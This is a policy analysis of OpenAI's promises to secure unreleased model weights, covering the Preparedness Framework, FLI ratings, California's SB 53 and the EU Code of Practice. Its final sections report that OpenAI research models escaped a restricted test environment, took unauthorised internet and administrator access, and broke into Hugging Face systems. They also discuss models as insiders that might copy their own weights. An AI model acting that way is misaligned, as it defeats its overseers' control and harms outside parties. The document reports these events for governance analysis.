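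It is also unclear how binding the list is. The appendix is headed "Illustrative safeguards, controls, and efficacy assessments", and OpenAI warns there that its examples are not a definitive list of what it will do. Yet the part on security begins "We will require the following practices for High capability models", and the main text refers to it as the standard that such models must meet. The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared company policies in *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) and described OpenAI's framework as having "only illustrative examples" of security controls. That description fits the heading but overlooks the explicit requirement below it.

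The same comparison shows a clearer weakness in OpenAI's list of controls, which neither defines the attackers it is meant to stop nor uses RAND's scale. Anthropic had defined which attackers its security standard was and was not meant to stop. Google had tied its security levels to RAND's scale, although it did not specify the measures for each level. OpenAI's list refers to general standards such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2, so an outsider cannot tell whether the High standard is meant to stop a criminal gang, a disgruntled engineer or a foreign intelligence service.

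OpenAI soon released GPT-5 under the High threshold for biological and chemical risks, according to the Future of Life Institute. From then on, OpenAI's own policy required the listed security controls for its flagship model. The safeguards the institute listed for GPT-5, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring accounts, all addressed misuse by customers and would not stop someone from stealing the weights.

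The framework leaves the final decision with OpenAI's management. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate can reject them and accept the remaining risk. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI later included a separate section on security risk management in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document on complying with new laws.

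### Other ratings in 2025 and 2026

None of the other major ratings grades OpenAI separately on protecting weights. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's index, in which a panel of experts grades companies from A to F. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that summer, gave OpenAI a C overall, and the following winter's edition gave it a C+. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, gave it a C again, with 2.28 points out of 4.3. That still put it second of nine companies, behind Anthropic.

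None of the 37 indicators in the July 2026 edition is solely about the security of weights. The subject comes up mainly under safety frameworks, where OpenAI got a C+, but that grade also covers how the company identifies, analyses and manages risks of every kind. Each of the seven experts on the panel decided how much each indicator counted within a category, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. So readers can't tell from the C+ what the experts thought of OpenAI's security. The institute's indicator on the Seoul commitments counts towards the grade for information sharing instead.

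The index is based on public documents and a survey of the companies, which OpenAI completed. The survey has 34 questions on whistleblowing, outside testing of models, internal use of AI, and safety practices and teams, but no section on security. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, which would make the High security standard harder to waive. It also found that safety frameworks across the industry sometimes lacked independent audits.

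In August 2024, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also examined an early group of the frameworks that companies published around the Seoul summit. METR reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) that every policy it studied included a commitment to protect the weights of more dangerous models against increasingly sophisticated thieves, so such a promise does little to distinguish one company from another.

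*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management in AI and other high-risk industries. These criteria are more demanding than the Seoul text, which does not define "robust security controls". The grades cover only what companies have promised in writing, so a company could get a high grade for a detailed security policy and then fail to follow it.

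Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered a different finding from the July 2026 index, that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments. For OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, the Future of Life Institute meant their promises to pause development unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. It did not report that OpenAI had withdrawn or weakened its promise to protect unreleased weights.

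## Law overtakes the pledge in 2026

By August 2026, OpenAI's voluntary promises about unreleased weights overlapped with enforceable rules in California and the European Union. California requires large AI developers to publish and follow a security policy, while the EU also expects their security to stop certain kinds of attackers. In July 2026, OpenAI's own models compromised part of its research infrastructure, a kind of threat the White House pledge does not mention.

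### California: publish a policy and follow it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million.

These companies must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes their approach to ten subjects (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). One subject is how the company stops people inside or outside it from altering or transferring unreleased weights without permission. The law sets no minimum standard for this and does not require companies to limit access by job function or run an insider threat detection program. A company that honestly described weak security and stuck to it would therefore arguably comply on this point.

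Under the law, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to follow its framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about following it. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Lawmakers reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis, and it is now less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face it.

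California might never learn of a theft of weights. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but stolen weights count only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". A spy who copied a model and studied it would injure nobody, so the developer would not have to report the theft under that heading. The public also has no right to see the reports companies file.

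The law's whistleblower protections may do more for weight security. Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents can tell the attorney general if they reasonably believe their company is breaking the law, which includes ignoring its own framework. The company may not retaliate, and a large developer must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law. William Saunders described weak access controls to the Senate only after leaving OpenAI, but a security engineer who found similar problems today could report them while still working there.

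*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, contrasted California's approach with the RAISE Act, a bill passed in New York that required companies to have reasonable cybersecurity protections. ARI argued that such a requirement would provide recourse against companies that fail to protect the public. Under it, a court could find a company's security policy too weak, whereas under California's law the main question is whether the company followed its own policy.

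### The EU: stop certain attackers

The EU's rules come closer to requiring a specific level of security. Its AI Act calls for "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure that holds them. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) explains what this involves. Companies can comply with the Act another way, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes, but OpenAI follows the code and has made its Irish subsidiary responsible for compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety and security chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

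A company that follows the code must set a "Security Goal" naming the attackers it intends to stop. It has some freedom in choosing the goal, but must include insiders and outside hackers who do not work for a state. The code describes these hackers as comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months to work, a budget of up to €1 million and major attack infrastructure of their own. Together, the insiders and hackers roughly match RAND's SL3. The company must also include any other attackers it expects. For OpenAI, that would presumably mean foreign states, which it said in 2024 it would eventually need to withstand.

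An appendix to the code covers all three duties in the White House pledge, in much more detail:

- **Secure environment:** The company keeps a register of every device that stores weights, encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypts them only into temporary memory.
- **Limited access:** Only people and software that need access get it, and the company checks their permissions at least every six months.
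- **Insider threats:** The company runs background checks, trains staff to recognise insider threats, periodically tests employees' integrity, and sets up alerts for weights copied to devices it does not manage.

A company can replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same purpose, but it must justify the change to the EU's AI Office. The code also exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are free to download. OpenAI's older models therefore become exempt as freely available ones surpass them. This has probably already happened to o1, OpenAI's flagship at the end of 2024.

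OpenAI must give the AI Office a report on each model when it puts the model on the market, redacted only where national security law requires it. The report must state the company's Security Goal and explain how its security measures meet that goal. It also includes any available outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows. If an unauthorised person or the model itself gains access to securely stored weights, the company normally has five days from learning of it to tell the AI Office, even if nobody has been hurt. This lets a regulator check OpenAI's security in a way the pledge did not, but the public gets only a summary with sensitive details removed.

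The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, inspect models and order recalls. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to an August 2026 report by the news site The Next Web.

### What OpenAI published

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026. It is both the framework California requires and the public summary of OpenAI's framework for the EU. The table matches the controls listed in the document's security section to the three duties.

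| Control | Nearest duty | What OpenAI leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Weights encrypted in storage and in transit, on sites with controlled entry and inspections | Secure environment | Whether weights stay encrypted while a model is running |
| Approval by more than one person, multifactor login and detailed logs | Limited access | How many people have access, and how approvers decide |
| Interfaces to the weights limited to authorised staff, with caps on the rate of access | Limited access, secure environment | How often it reviews permissions |
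| Screening and training of employees and contractors, and monitoring for unusual activity | Insider threat detection | Who does the monitoring, and whether anyone has tested it |
| Models run in isolated environments, with outgoing connections restricted by default | Secure environment | Which exceptions it allows |
| Outside audits, certification and simulated attacks | None directly, but they help outsiders check | The results |

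OpenAI does not say which attackers these controls should stop, or which of RAND's levels they meet. It may have told the AI Office, because the code requires the company to state a Security Goal. The document is less specific about insider threats than OpenAI's 2025 answers to the G7, in which the company said it had a dedicated team and program.

California's law gives companies a reason to be vague. It penalises a company for breaking its framework but not for leaving a control out of it, so every specific promise adds legal risk. OpenAI says it requires more than one person to approve access to weights, and an investigator could establish whether that is true. Proving that the company had broken its promise to keep access "tightly managed" would be much harder.

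OpenAI's more demanding promises may also be harder to enforce. The company says its *Preparedness Framework* contains practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". These include limiting access by job function and publishing summaries of outside audits, neither of which appears in the new document's security section. Since OpenAI has designated the new document as its framework under California law, the attorney general might not be able to penalise the company for breaking promises that appear only in the *Preparedness Framework*. A misleading public statement about how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk could still violate that law.

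### Has the pledge expired?

The companies intended the White House pledge to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force. California's law covers unreleased weights and threats from inside and outside the company, and the EU's code covers all three duties. Because the clause refers to the same "issues", not the same obligations, a law would not have to copy the pledge to replace it. European rules can also affect security in the United States, because OpenAI is unlikely to guard the same model's weights less carefully at home.

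There are also good reasons to think the pledge is still in effect. OpenAI made it to the US federal government, and the signatories may have expected a federal law to replace it. California requires none of the three duties, and both sets of rules leave out some models that the pledge covers. California's law excludes models stronger than GPT-4 but trained with less computing power than its threshold, and the EU's code stops protecting models that freely available ones have overtaken. The clause also applies to all eight commitments together, and California's law does not address some of the others, such as helping people identify AI-generated images and audio.

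OpenAI does not appear to have declared an end to its voluntary commitments. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, it said that after a safety incident it considers whether to contact outsiders "under any voluntary commitments", but did not name the White House pledge.

The pledge probably still applies, at least to models that the newer rules don't cover. If it has expired, OpenAI is no longer committed to the White House to limit access to those models' weights by job function or to run an insider threat detection program, though its broader, open-ended Seoul promise of "robust security controls" still applies.

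### The models as a threat

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted environment during internal tests of their hacking ability and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure. They also broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never meant to release was mainly responsible.

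OpenAI did not say in that August post that the models had reached any weights, nor did it say so in its first statement on 21 July or the updates it added that month (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI also published a longer technical report in August. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covered that report without mentioning weights.

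That leaves some uncertainty, because the models gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure on 19 July. At OpenAI's request, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research independently investigated the models' behaviour, but their investigation covered only 7 to 13 July. OpenAI said that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, had helped it validate its understanding of the whole incident.

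OpenAI later quarantined the research model's weights and said it was tightening access to weights more generally. These steps do not show that anyone had taken the weights, since the company also had reason to stop its own staff from running a dangerous model. OpenAI said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model. It had said two months earlier that it already encrypted stored weights, so it may have meant an additional layer of encryption.

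The incident also exposed problems with controls that OpenAI had just described publicly. On 26 May, two days before OpenAI published its framework, a model gained internet access it was not supposed to have. An internal team noticed such access in late May, and a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but Axios reported that on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI's monitoring detected some of the activity, but the company did not respond in time. OpenAI now expects staff to pause activity that triggers the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. California's law does not specify whether a company breaks its framework if a promised control is in place but fails.

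The White House pledge calls for protection against hackers and insiders, and an insider threat normally means a person. But a model working inside a company's systems can also find passwords, look for weaknesses and try to copy files. The pledge's duty to provide a secure environment is broad enough to cover this, but an insider threat program designed to watch employees might miss it. The European Commission's code explicitly counts AI models as potential insiders, including models that try to copy out their own weights. OpenAI partly follows this approach in its framework, which lists isolating running models among its protections against insider threats.

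In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident, and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. The five-day reporting deadline in the European Commission's code also covers serious cyberattacks involving a company's model. It is unclear whether the deadline applied here, because Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research and testing on models before they go on the market, and OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible.
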